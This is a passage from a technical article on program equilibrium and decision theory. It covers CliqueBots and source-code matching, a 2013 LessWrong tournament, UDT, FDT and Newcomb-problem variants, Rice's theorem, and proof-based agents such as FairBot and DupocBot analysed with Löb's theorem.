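| All the same | 3 |
| Nine the same, one different | 2.78 for the nine, 1 for the other |
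| Two groups of five | 1.89 |
| Five pairs | 1.22 |
| All different | 1 |

In the last row, ten players that are all meant to cooperate do no better than ten DefectBots. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

The programs that support other outcomes are just as fragile, because their texts include the agreed actions and the punishments. A player who writes 1/2 where the other writes 0.5 breaks the agreement. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing their texts.

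Howard compares MIRROR with the "green-beard effect", a biological hypothesis in which one gene gives its carriers a visible label, such as a green beard, and also makes them help others with that label. A mutant that grows the beard without helping can exploit the rest. Requiring an exact match prevents this because the label is the entire program, so an opponent cannot copy it without also copying the instruction to cooperate.

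### Agreeing on the text

Two players who write CliqueBots separately are unlikely to produce the same text. If a programmer can add or omit a harmless space at 20 places, there are 1,048,576 versions. Each is in equilibrium with its own copy, and nothing in the rules favours one over the others. Tennenholtz prints two versions, one that compares `my-program` with `the-other-player-program` and one that compares `P1` with `P2`, and they would defect against each other if run exactly as printed.

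The players therefore have to settle on a text before submitting, for example by publishing a file that both can copy. The agreement needs no outside enforcement, because a player who expects the other to submit the published file loses at least 2 by submitting anything else. But the players must either communicate or know of a standard version and expect each other to use it.

A list of acceptable texts would let a program cooperate with more than its exact copies, but such lists are hard to write. Suppose A and B are CliqueBots with different source texts, and A's author adds B's text to A as a second acceptable text. The edited A cooperates with B, but B has no such list and defects, so A's author gets 0 and B's gets 5. If both authors add the other's original text, each program checks for a text that its opponent no longer has, and both defect.

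Programmers can avoid this by building the two programs together, so that each program can reconstruct the other's final text. Howard mentions a pair, P and Q, that recognise each other but not themselves. The recursion theorem for several programs, which Imamura used for the two servers, allows larger groups. Adding a member later means rewriting every program in the group. Barasz and colleagues object that with such lists, people have to do all the reasoning about whom to trust before the programs meet.

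A fixed list is easier to use when only one of the two programs has to recognise the other's text. Howard imagines a program on a fast computer that calculates what any slower opponent will do and then makes the same move. Someone writing a slow program can store the fast program's text and have the slow program cooperate when that text appears. The slow program's text can then change without ending the cooperation, because the fast program responds only to its move. But slow programs with different texts still defect against each other.

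Howard's other suggestion is to compare only the routines that the two programs use for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the rest of their source code can differ. A program then also has to check that its opponent will use the routine, since a defector could include a matching routine and never call it.

### The 2013 LessWrong tournament

In 2013, members of the forum LessWrong held a program game under rules that made this kind of agreement almost impossible. Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. If a program failed to do so, it scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if the program had defected. Programs could not read files, so an entrant who wanted a program to use its own source code had to write a quine.

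Each program played every other program once but never itself, so an exact-match test could help only if someone else submitted the same text. The organiser allowed one entry per person or team and banned entrants from copying each other's code, but let them describe how their programs behaved. One participant observed that without a limit on entries, the winner would be whoever could submit the most copies of a program that cooperates only with itself.

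Of the 21 entries, three cooperated with everyone. Several ran the opponent's code to see how it responded to a particular program, and some of these set a timer in case the run took too long. One looked for words such as "quine" and "eval" in the opponent's source code. Another was meant to copy the opponent's move if the opponent could reproduce its own source code, but it defected in every game.

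A more hostile entry cooperated with programs that always cooperated. Against any other program, it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that ran it twice would exceed the ten-second limit and score 0 instead of the 1 point for mutual defection.

The three highest scorers ignored the source code altogether and chose at random. The winner defected 80% of the time, and the next two defected half the time. A participant later ran the tournament another 100 times to reduce the effect of luck:

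| Entry | Tournament score | Average over 100 more runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 80% defection | 39 | 34.95 |
| Random, 50% defection | 38 | 32.03 |
| Random, 50% defection | 36 | 32.48 |
| Defected in every game | 34 | 36.15 |
| Waited nine seconds, then defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| Always cooperated (three entries) | 24, 26 and 28 | about 26.1 each |

By average score, the original winner fell to third place, behind the two entries that defected against almost everyone. Luck had decided the original order. The three cooperators' scores also suggest this, since they followed the same strategy but finished up to four points apart. The averages still describe only this group of entries. Several participants said they had little time or were unfamiliar with Scheme, and some programs contained errors.

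A CliqueBot with no copy in the field would have defected in all 20 of its games. The entry that always defected came second on average, but a CliqueBot might have scored differently because other programs would have read different source code. The results provide little evidence about how exact matching performs when players can agree to submit the same source code.

The rule against self-play also means that an author needs a partner to benefit from self-recognition. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an author didn't need one, because each program played a copy of itself as well as the other entries. Those programs could not read each other's code, so one that Howard mentions, by J. Graaskamp, tried to identify its copy from how the copy played the first 56 moves.

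## Using an exact match in Newcomb-type problems

When CliqueBot finds an exact match, it follows an instruction that its programmer wrote for one game. An agent that faces many problems needs a rule for choosing what to do after a match, whatever the payoffs are, and updateless decision theory (UDT) provides one.

### How UDT looks for copies of itself

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai's agent has source code S, an input X, a program that describes the world, and preferences about how that program runs. It chooses its output Y in four steps:

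1. Obtain S, for example by quining.
2. Find every place where the world program runs S on X.
3. For each possible Y, work out how the world program would run if all those places returned Y.
4. Return the Y with the best result.

For Newcomb's problem, the world program could look like this, where `A` stands for the agent's whole source code in quotation marks and `x` for a quoted description of the problem:

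```
if run(A, x) == "one":        # the predictor's simulation
    closed_box = 1000000
else:
    closed_box = 0

if run(A, x) == "one":        # the real choice
    payoff = closed_box
else:
    payoff = closed_box + 1000
```

The agent can carry out the four steps with a short function:

```
def choose(world, x):
    call = "run(%r, %r)" % (me, x)
    scores = {}
    for answer in ["one", "both"]:
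        edited = world.replace(call, repr(answer))
        scores[answer] = payoff_of(edited)
    return max(scores, key=scores.get)
```

The string `call` is the exact text the world program uses to run this agent on this problem. For each answer, the function replaces every such call with that answer, and `payoff_of` runs the edited program and reads the payoff. The world's text contains the agent's text, so an agent that stored the world's text in full would run into the same regress that stops a program from quoting itself. The agent can instead store the world as a template and fill the gaps with `me`.

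| Answer tried | Closed box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| both | $0 | $1,000 |

The agent returns "one". It never has to simulate itself, because the edit removes every call to the agent's code before the edited program starts.

CDT would edit only the second call, which represents the act, so "both" would score $1,000 more. TDT would edit both calls, as UDT does, because under the formula in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, it calculates expected payoff on the supposition that "this computation yields A".

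An agent that is unsure which program describes its world can give each candidate a weight and add up the weighted results. In Dai's example, Counterfactual Mugging, the agent starts with $100 and Omega tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for the $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the prediction is accurate, an agent that pays ends up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way. A UDT agent pays even after seeing the coin land heads, because it still counts the program in which the coin landed tails when it scores its output.

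### Replacing calls and searching for proofs

The function `choose` works only if it finds every call to the agent. Suppose the predictor stores the agent's source code in two halves and joins them just before the simulation. The search misses the simulated call to the agent, so that call stays in the edited program. When `payoff_of` runs the edited program, the call starts another copy of the agent, which edits and runs the world again, and so on without end.

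Dai's rule covers such cases in principle, because it counts the logical consequences of an output as well as the direct ones. If a program S′ always returns what S returns, choosing S's output also determines the output of S′. The same is true if S′ returns only the first bit of S's output. But the agent has to discover these connections by reasoning, and Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that can do this.

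In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, uses the proof search described earlier for this reasoning. A reader asked what advantage that has over replacing every call with a constant. "Admittedly, not much", Slepnev answered, except that the agent will notice if the world calls a second program that provably returns the same value. Slepnev mainly wanted to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider actions it will not take.

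Proof search can go wrong where call replacement does not. S returns only one output, so for every other Y, the statement "if S returns Y, the payoff is u" is true for any u, because its "if" part is false. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives the example of an agent that can take either $5 or $10. If there were a proof that the agent takes the $5, there would also be a proof that it does not take the $10, and therefore a proof that "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". If the agent's search reaches this statement before "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10", the agent compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.

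An agent that knows its own search order can follow this argument too. Its axioms therefore prove that if there is a proof that it takes the $5, then it takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, a system such as Peano arithmetic that proves "if P has a proof, then P is true" also proves P. So there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, and the agent finds the misleading statement and takes the smaller sum without making a logical error.

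Vladimir Nesov's remedy is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and takes that action at once if it finds one. The agent would make any such proof false, so a system that proves only true statements contains none. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* applies the remedy to Newcomb's problem. The world's code alone yields proofs that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. If there were also a proof that taking one box pays $42, the contradiction between the two values would prove that the agent does not take one box, and the remedy rules out any proof of that.

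Benson-Tilsen proves that no other search strategy guarantees the best result for the simple agents in the paper, but is not wholly satisfied with an agent that seems to undermine its own self-knowledge. Call replacement does not require this, because it runs a different program in which the calls return the answer being tested, instead of reasoning from a false statement about the original program.

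### When the predictor simulates a named program

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor simulates whoever is playing. The forum user drnickbone asked in *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012) what happens if the predictor always simulates the same program. In that post's Problem 1, the predictor always simulates a TDT agent, though the player may be running a different program.

In code, the predictor's line now runs a fixed program `T`, which follows TDT, while the other line runs the player's program `A`. If the player is `T`, `choose` finds its own text in both calls, and the problem is the same as Newcomb's. Any other player finds its text only in the second call. Since `T` takes one box, the closed box is full for every player, and a player other than `T` can take both boxes without causing the closed one to be empty.

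| Player | Payoff for one box | Payoff for both |
|---|---|---|
| T | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Any other program | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

The gap between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 is small, but drnickbone notes that the transparent box could hold up to $1 million, which would let the others win up to twice as much as T. The gap is larger in the ten-box game described earlier, which a TDT agent wins only a tenth of the time. Any other agent always wins because it can work out that the ten boxes tie, which means the money is in box 1.

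### Alice, Bob and one comment

"A TDT agent" could mean any of countless programs, but Omega has to run one in particular. One participant in the discussion therefore proposed that the agent should output a strategy that includes a byte-by-byte comparison:

```
def agent(simulated):
    if simulated == me:
        return "one"
    return "both"
```

Two programs, Alice and Bob, both contain this function and differ only in a comment that gives the program's name. Omega simulates Alice and shows the player Alice's source code, both in the simulation and in the actual game.

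If Alice is playing, the texts and inputs match, so the simulation must have given the same answer she gives. She takes one box and gets $1,000,000. If Bob is playing, the comparison fails at the comment. The simulation compared Alice's text with itself and took one box, and Bob's choice can't change that, so he takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

If Alice and Bob used a decision procedure that ignored comments, they would return the same answer on the same input. Bob could then take both boxes only if the simulated Alice did too, and both programs would get $1,000,000. Adding the comparison raises Bob's payoff by $1,000 and leaves Alice's unchanged.

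The proposal met the objection that it would turn TDT agents into CliqueBots. If Bob treats Alice as a stranger because of a comment, the two will presumably defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The participant who had introduced Alice and Bob replied that an agent can keep track of two kinds of similarity:

```
def relation(other):
    if other == me:
        return "identical"
    if strip_comments(other) == strip_comments(me):
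        return "same except comments"
    return "different"
```

Suppose the rest of the code uses only this result and the rules of the problem.

| Problem | Result in Alice's run | Result in Bob's run | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, Omega simulates Alice | identical | same except comments | Alice one, Bob both |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice against Bob | same except comments | same except comments | both cooperate |

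In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two runs continue from this point with the same instructions and the same data, so they must choose the same action. Each can then compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection and choose to cooperate. In Problem 1, the two results differ, so the answers may differ too.

Two programs that follow the same procedure may still act differently, because they may face different problems. Another participant asked how the code Bob reads could be a copy in one problem and not in the other, when it is the same code. Bob judges the code to be "same except comments" both times, but the program Bob is reading about is in a different situation in each problem. In Problem 1, Alice is looking at Alice, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice is looking at Bob.

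The comparison does not help Alice. As drnickbone pointed out, every version of TDT has its own Problem 1, in which Omega simulates exactly that version. Rewriting the program cannot help, because Omega would then simulate the rewritten version. The simulation returns whatever the program returns, so the program gets either $1,000,000 or $1,000, and never $1,001,000.

### When Omega does not show the code

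Omega might also refuse to reveal whose code it ran, which makes the byte-by-byte comparison impossible. The player must then estimate the probability p that the simulated program was an exact copy. Taking one box raises the expected contents of the closed box by p × $1,000,000 and gives up $1,000, so it pays if p exceeds 0.001. One participant advised taking one box if there is any chance of being the simulated agent, which is too strong for these payoffs.

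The threshold causes trouble when there are many versions of a program. Suppose Omega picks one program at random to simulate from a million TDT agents that differ only in a comment. A program that counts only exact copies has a one-in-a-million chance of being the one simulated, so it calculates that taking one box gains $1 on average and loses $1,000, and it takes both. All the others do the same, including the simulated one, so the closed box is empty and every player gets $1,000. If they ignored comments, they would all take one box and get $1,000,000. Exact matching fails in the same way among CliqueBots with different spacing.

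Another variant does not treat TDT specially. Omega tosses a fair coin, simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails, and does not say which it simulated. The simulated CDT agent takes both boxes and the simulated TDT agent takes one, so the closed box is full half the time, regardless of who is playing.

- The CDT player gets $1,001,000 or $1,000, an average of $501,000.
- The TDT player gets $1,000,000 or $0, an average of $500,000.

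A comment in the thread mistakenly gives CDT's average as $500,500. The CDT player collects the extra $1,000 every time, not just half the time.

The TDT agent would lose by imitating its rival. If it also took both boxes, Omega would always find a simulated agent that takes both, and each player would get $1,000. Another participant treated the two theories as players who each settle half of the simulations:

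| | Other theory takes one | Other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Take both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

The table shows the average payoff of the theory choosing the row. Taking one box is worth $499,000 more in either column. On this view, CDT makes an expensive mistake and finishes ahead only because half of the cost falls on TDT. That is a fair account of what each theory could gain by changing its answer, but TDT still finishes behind CDT in this game, even though TDT has the best available policy and CDT could have done much better.

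### Locating an agent by its origin

Kosoy's *Identity and quining in UDT* (2015) arrives at the same kind of problem in a different way. In its "anti-Newcomb problem", Omega fills the boxes according to what a UDT agent would do in the player's place. A UDT player gets $1,000,000, and a CDT player gets $1,001,000. A UDT agent that knew this problem was coming would choose to rewrite itself as something else. Kosoy takes this as a sign that UDT in its usual form is flawed.

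Kosoy traces the flaw to the search for copies. UDT treats every run of its source code as its own choice, even runs with no other connection to the agent. The people who build an agent know where it is, such as inside a particular robot, and Kosoy sees no reason to let it regard itself as something else that happens to share its code. In Kosoy's view, the agent should identify itself by where it came from.

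To state the idea exactly, Kosoy introduces a precursor P, a program that writes the agent. P stands for the programmer, or for the agent's earlier self before it rewrote its code. Let f be a policy, which gives an output for every input. Ordinary UDT picks the policy that maximises

E[payoff | S follows f],

where E is the average over everything the agent is unsure of, including the results of calculations it has not finished. It then returns f's output for the input it received. Kosoy's first revision replaces S with whatever P writes:

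E[payoff | the program that P writes follows f].

The formula does not mention the agent's source code, so the agent no longer needs a quine. But it leaves a loophole. The agent may suspect that the program P writes uses this same formula, and Omega may be simulating a program that uses it too. Supposing that P's program takes one box then makes it more likely that the simulation does, and the agent may end up taking one box after all. Kosoy closes the loophole by supposing that P writes a plain lookup table:

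E[payoff | P writes a lookup table for f].

A table does no reasoning, so supposing that P wrote one gives no information about how Omega's program reasons. The time-limited version described earlier replaces the table with a program short enough to search for and run.

In Newcomb's problem, Omega simulates the program that P wrote. Changing what P writes changes both the forecast and the choice, so the agent takes one box. If Omega instead simulates a fixed UDT program, nothing that P writes affects the forecast, and the agent takes both boxes. If the fixed program follows Kosoy's rule, it also takes both boxes for the same reason, so the closed box is empty.

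| Program that Omega simulates | UDT player | Player that uses Kosoy's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A fixed UDT program | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| A fixed program that uses Kosoy's rule | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The main objection was to the last row. A commenter named Manfred argued that when Omega simulates the correct theory, a player using that same theory can determine what is in the box and should choose $1,000,000 over $1,000. Kosoy answered that, from the precursor's point of view, Omega's program already takes both boxes, so the closed box will be empty whatever the precursor writes, and no other agent would win more. For Kosoy, the correct theory is the one a rational precursor would build into its successor.

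Manfred varies the output of a piece of code wherever it runs, while Kosoy varies what one precursor writes. Kosoy's agent could find its own source code in Omega's program and know for certain that the two answers agree, but under its decision rule it ignores the match. When Omega simulates the player's own theory as a fixed program, Kosoy's agent therefore gets only $1,000, while a UDT player gets $1,000,000. When Omega simulates UDT instead, Kosoy's agent gets only $1,000 more than a UDT player.

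Another commenter worried that agents who identify themselves by origin would not cooperate with their copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though enabling such cooperation is a main purpose of quining. According to Kosoy, they would cooperate if their precursors were symmetric, because an assumption about what one precursor writes would then determine what the other writes. They would not cooperate with a copy that arose by coincidence, and Kosoy thinks this is right, since a UDT precursor would not choose to build a cooperator in that case either. The test therefore compares the agents' histories instead of their source code, and histories are harder to check. It also requires a formal description of the precursor. Kosoy granted that a human programmer could not realistically supply one, and planned instead to derive a generic precursor from a description of the agent's hardware.

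### Whether these are fair tests

Any decision theory can be made to lose by a problem that singles out its users for punishment. One of drnickbone's readers imagined an Alphabetic Decision Theory, which picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and an Omega that pays $1,000 to agents who follow this theory and tortures everyone else. Nobody would adopt the theory for that reason. Defenders of TDT and UDT therefore claim success only on fair problems, in which the payoff depends on what an agent does or would do and not on how it decides.

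Benson-Tilsen's paper gives an exact condition of this kind, under which a world is "behavioral" if any two agents that choose the same action in it receive the same payoff. In a game that drnickbone calls Discrimination, Omega leaves the closed box empty for anyone who runs TDT and fills it for everyone else. The game fails the condition because a TDT agent that takes one box gets $0, while any other agent that does the same gets $1,000,000. Problem 1 meets the condition because everyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and everyone who takes both gets $1,001,000. T is no exception, since it does not take both.

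But the condition compares only what agents actually do. It ignores what T would have received for taking both boxes, which is $1,000 by UDT's calculation. Several of drnickbone's readers thought the problem unfair for this reason. Every other player knows that it is not in the simulation, but T cannot know this, and this is because of what T is rather than anything it chose. One reader agreed that this is unfair and said that Yudkowsky's definition of a fair problem fails to capture it.

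drnickbone saw that this is much the same complaint that defenders of CDT make about Newcomb's problem. But in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that switched to one box would gain $999,000, because the predictor would simulate the switch. In Problem 1, T has no better option, and a different program in T's place wins more only because it is not the program Omega simulated.

One of the replies distinguishes two standards for "winning": doing as well as possible with the payoffs available to you, and doing better than other programs. Suppose Omega added $1 billion to the payoff of every CDT agent that played Newcomb's problem. A TDT agent could not win the most of all possible agents, but it should still take $1,000,000 over $1,000. T makes no mistake in Problem 1 by the first standard, though it loses by the second, as any given program does in some version of the problem.

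Kosoy hoped for a decision theory that is optimal on all problems where only decisions matter, and tried to answer the objection that this is impossible. In the objection, Omega runs a fixed copy of the supposedly correct theory and penalises any player who makes the same choice. If the theory is deterministic, an agent that follows it is always penalised, while an agent that does the opposite never is. If the theory chooses at random with equal probabilities, every player is equally likely to match it, so no rival does better. A commenter replied that Omega could penalise a particular set of probabilities instead. For the hardest version, in which Omega compares the player's probabilities with the theory's, Kosoy proposed giving the agent a random password that all its copies share and Omega cannot read. The commenter objected that Omega would then no longer be a predictor. Kosoy accepted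 that this restricts the problems the theory covers, since they still include Newcomb's.

### Evaluating an algorithm instead of an act

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper on functional decision theory (FDT) and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent considers what would happen if it took an action. Under FDT, as Schwarz reads it, the agent considers what would happen if FDT recommended that action to it and to everyone else who follows the theory. Schwarz thinks this is the wrong thing to consider. Suppose the closed box is transparent and the agent can see $1 million in it. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and it no longer matters what the box would have held if FDT had recommended something else.

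Schwarz also disputes that FDT agents do better. Among agents who see a full box, those who take both boxes leave with more, and the same is true among agents who see an empty one. FDT does better only if one also counts its effect on which situations an agent gets into. An engineer designing an agent would count that effect, but would have to reject FDT in a world where somebody punished its followers.

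Nate Soares, one of FDT's two authors, defends the shift from the person to the procedure in *Notes on “Can you control the past”*. He attributes control over the past to a decision procedure rather than to himself personally. In his account, the procedure determines the future that follows each of its runs, and one of those runs may have taken place inside the predictor. For a deterministic program with an exact copy, the proposition about matching runs supports the factual part of this account. Schwarz and Soares disagree about whether the run in front of the boxes should choose on behalf of the other run.

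In Schwarz's example Procreation, someone knows that having children would make their life miserable, but believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, this person would probably not exist, and they would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells them to have children, and its followers lead worse lives than followers of CDT. An agent that treats only exact copies of itself as making the same decision avoids this result in Schwarz's version, because parent and child have different memories and inputs. It would not avoid the result if the "father" were an earlier run of the same program on the same input, and had decided whether to start the present run.

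The most technical objection is that FDT asks the agent to suppose that a mathematical function returns a different output from its actual one, which is impossible. Mathematicians who suppose something impossible, such as a largest prime number, expect to derive a contradiction, and from a contradiction anything follows. By that standard, supposing that FDT recommends both boxes implies that the closed box is empty and also that it contains $1 million. Schwarz knows of no good account of how to reason from such a supposition, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call this FDT's main open question.

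Spurious proofs are the same difficulty in a formal setting. Call replacement avoids it when the agent can find every call, because replacing `run(A, x)` with `"both"` produces a program that can exist. Schwarz asks whether supposing that FDT gives a different output for one problem changes its output for others. Under call replacement it doesn't, because the edit leaves calls with any other input unchanged. But if a predictor runs a rewritten version of the agent, or only reasons about its code, the agent has no matching call to replace.

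## Recognising programs that are not exact copies

A test for identical source code rejects a rewritten copy, even one that gives the same answer on every input. A test for functional equivalence would accept that copy, but no program can perform this test correctly for all programs.

### Why no general test exists

A theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 concerns properties that depend only on what a program outputs, not on how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Giving the same output as this agent on every input is one such property.

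A quine makes the proof short. Suppose `same(p, q)` always halts and correctly reports whether p and q are equivalent. Let `defect_bot` be the text of DefectBot, and build `me` as before:

```
def contrary(other):
    if same(me, defect_bot):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

If `same` reports that this program is equivalent to DefectBot, the program always cooperates, so it is not equivalent. If `same` reports that it is not, the program always defects, so it is equivalent. Either way `same` is wrong. The program halts whenever `same` does, so the test remains impossible even if players may submit only programs that halt.

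If running time and input length are limited, a checker could compare two programs by running both on every input. But in a program game the input is another program, and there are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ texts of 10,000 characters, too many to test.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent needs to know how its opponent will act after reading the agent's text. Even a perfect equivalence test would not be enough to establish this, because each program reads the other's text and so receives a different input. For example, suppose a comment is added to a CliqueBot's code but not to its template. The new program is equivalent to the original, because both cooperate only with the original text, but the original defects against it.

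Programmers often get around Rice's theorem by testing for a stricter property that a program can check. Cooper and colleagues wanted to know whether a simulated program's action depends on its private random numbers, which is undecidable. Their programs instead check whether the simulated program reads those numbers. This check sometimes flags a program that reads a random number and ignores it, but never misses a real dependence.

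### Comparing normalised text

The cheapest substitute is to rewrite both texts in a standard form and compare the results. Python's `ast` module turns source code into a syntax tree, which leaves out comments and spacing. The following function also renames the variables that a program assigns, in order of appearance in the tree:

```
import ast

def normal(text):
    tree = ast.parse(text)
    names = [n for n in ast.walk(tree) if isinstance(n, ast.Name)]
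    own = {n.id for n in names if isinstance(n.ctx, ast.Store)}
    new = {}
    for n in names:
        if n.id in own:
            n.id = new.setdefault(n.id, "v%d" % len(new))
    return ast.dump(tree)
```

Normalisation rewrites each program into a normal form, which is the same for `x = 2; print(x)` and `count=2; print(count)`. If every rewriting rule preserves behaviour, two programs with the same normal form are equivalent. The computation required is roughly proportional to the length of the text.

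A careless rule breaks the guarantee. Consider these two programs:

```
a = min(3, 5); min = 0; print(a)
a = max(3, 5); max = 0; print(a)
```

The two programs print 3 and 5, but the function above gives them the same normal form. Each program calls a built-in function and later assigns a value to that function's name, so the renaming rule treats the name as an ordinary variable. A defector could use such a gap to pass as a cooperator.

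If two CliqueBots are quines that differ in one comment, removing comments from their code does not make them match, because each program's template also contains its version of the comment as part of a string. Ignoring the template would be unsafe, because an opponent could hide a false self-description there. The agent can instead fill in the opponent's template and check that the result equals the opponent's whole text. If it does, the template is accurate, and the agent can leave it out and compare the rest. Both programs must apply the same rules.

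Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed the comments and renamed the identifiers in 239 programs, but traces of the original name remained inside strings in about 2% of them.

Normalisation handles only the differences that its rules cover. Matching `x + x` with `2 * x` would take another rule, and by Rice's theorem no list of rules covers every case.

In *Program Equilibrium: A Program Reasoning Approach* (2013), Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge replace text comparison with conditions about what the other players' programs do. They model each program as a decision tree and use model checking, a standard method for verifying that a system satisfies a logical condition. They call an outcome coherent if each player's action follows from the conditions in that player's program. The rule that Rubinstein found ambiguous, cooperating if and only if the opponent does, has two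 coherent outcomes. They also identify a condition under which there is only one coherent outcome.

### Searching for a proof of cooperation

A program can avoid this ambiguity by cooperating only if it finds a proof that the opponent will. Barasz and colleagues call such a program FairBot and trace it to a 2010 forum post by cousin_it. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs*, studied a version with an explicit limit of k symbols on the proof. They named it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

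```
def dupoc(other):
    claim = "run(%r, %r) == 'C'" % (other, me)
    if proof_exists(claim, k):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

DupocBot tries to prove a claim about what its opponent does when the opponent reads DupocBot's source code, so the claim has to include that code, which DupocBot gets by quining. If the axioms prove only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, because there is no proof that the defector cooperates.

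Löb's theorem shows that two such programs cooperate when they meet. This result is less obvious because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs.

Suppose A and B are two FairBots with different texts and no limit on proof length. Let P be the statement "A and B cooperate with each other", and write □P for "P has a proof". If P has a proof, A can find a proof that B cooperates, and B can find one that A cooperates. Both then cooperate, so P is true. This argument uses only the two programs' source code, so the axioms can prove

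□P → P.

By Löb's theorem, the axioms then prove P as well, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a statement L that reads "if L has a proof, then P". L is built from a template with a gap, in the same way as a quine.

1. Suppose L has a proof. The axioms can verify that proof, so they also prove □L. Combining L with □L proves P. Therefore □L → □P.
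2. Since □P → P, it follows that □L → P.
3. But "□L → P" is exactly what L says, so steps 1 and 2 have proved L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and by step 2, P is true. ∎

The argument does not work for mutual defection, because neither program responds to a proof of defection by defecting. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") does, so by the same reasoning two copies of it defect against each other if their proof limit is large enough.

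If proofs are limited to k symbols, the proof of P must also fit within that limit. The bounded version of Löb's theorem guarantees this for every k above some threshold, but does not give the threshold. The larger difficulty is search time, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with k. Duclaux and colleagues call a complete search impractical and work out what their programs do by mathematical argument instead of running them. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a program such as a large neural network.

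In Newcomb's problem, the same kind of search can find a rewritten version of the agent in the predictor's code, at the same cost.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so FairBot earns 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. Since CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

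### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in November 2026 with a symmetry argument. Swapping C and D throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. Their proof system treats the names of the two actions alike, so swapping them in any proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

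Suppose DupocBot plays a and CupodBot plays b. Swapping C and D in both programs reverses both actions. It also turns each program into the other, so the match is the same with the players' seats exchanged. The new DupocBot, which was CupodBot, plays the opposite of b. DupocBot must still play a in this match, so a is the opposite of b. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. This holds for every k. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DupocBot earns 5 and CupodBot earns 0.

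Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The work took about two months and produced about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents. Of these, 96,000 establish that the proof system can verify its own proofs in a reasonable length. Critch, Dennis and Russell had assumed that the length of a verification is proportional to the length of the proof it checks. The Lean version proves a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for Löb's theorem.

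The work also corrected a published example, a program by Critch, Dennis and Russell that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and defects if it finds one. They thought it would cooperate with CooperateBot, but it always defects if the limit on its proof search is large enough. A proof of the claim would make the program defect, which makes the "if" part false and the claim true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists whatever the opponent does.

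Twelve programs form 78 pairings, counting each program against itself. The Lean proofs settle the outcomes of 69. The other nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search has failed. For example, one program defects if it can prove that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's, and otherwise cooperates. Suppose it plays DupocBot, and each searches only for proofs of at most k symbols. The first program's search fails, so it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within the same limit, that this search fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists. If it does, both cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects while the other program cooperates. Whether two length-limited PrudentBots cooperate depends on the same kind of question.

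### Simulating the opponent and stopping at random

Running the opponent is much simpler than proving something about it, but two programs that simulate each other need some way to stop. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that occasionally cooperates without looking at its opponent:

```
def agent(other):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return "C"
    return run(other, me)
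```

Here too the program needs its own text, because it has to run the opponent with `me` as input. When two copies meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on until one of them cooperates without running the other. Every earlier program in the chain copies that move, so the two players always cooperate.

If the probability of cooperating outright is ε, a chain contains 1/ε calls on average, or 20 when ε = 0.05. The probability that a chain exceeds 90 calls is then 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. The opponent's source code can be completely different as long as it cooperates in return. Oesterheld compares the program with tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

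However, the program cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, which lowers its own average payoff from 1 to 0.95 and raises DefectBot's from 1 to 1.2. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain of calls, to an average of 100 when ε = 0.01.

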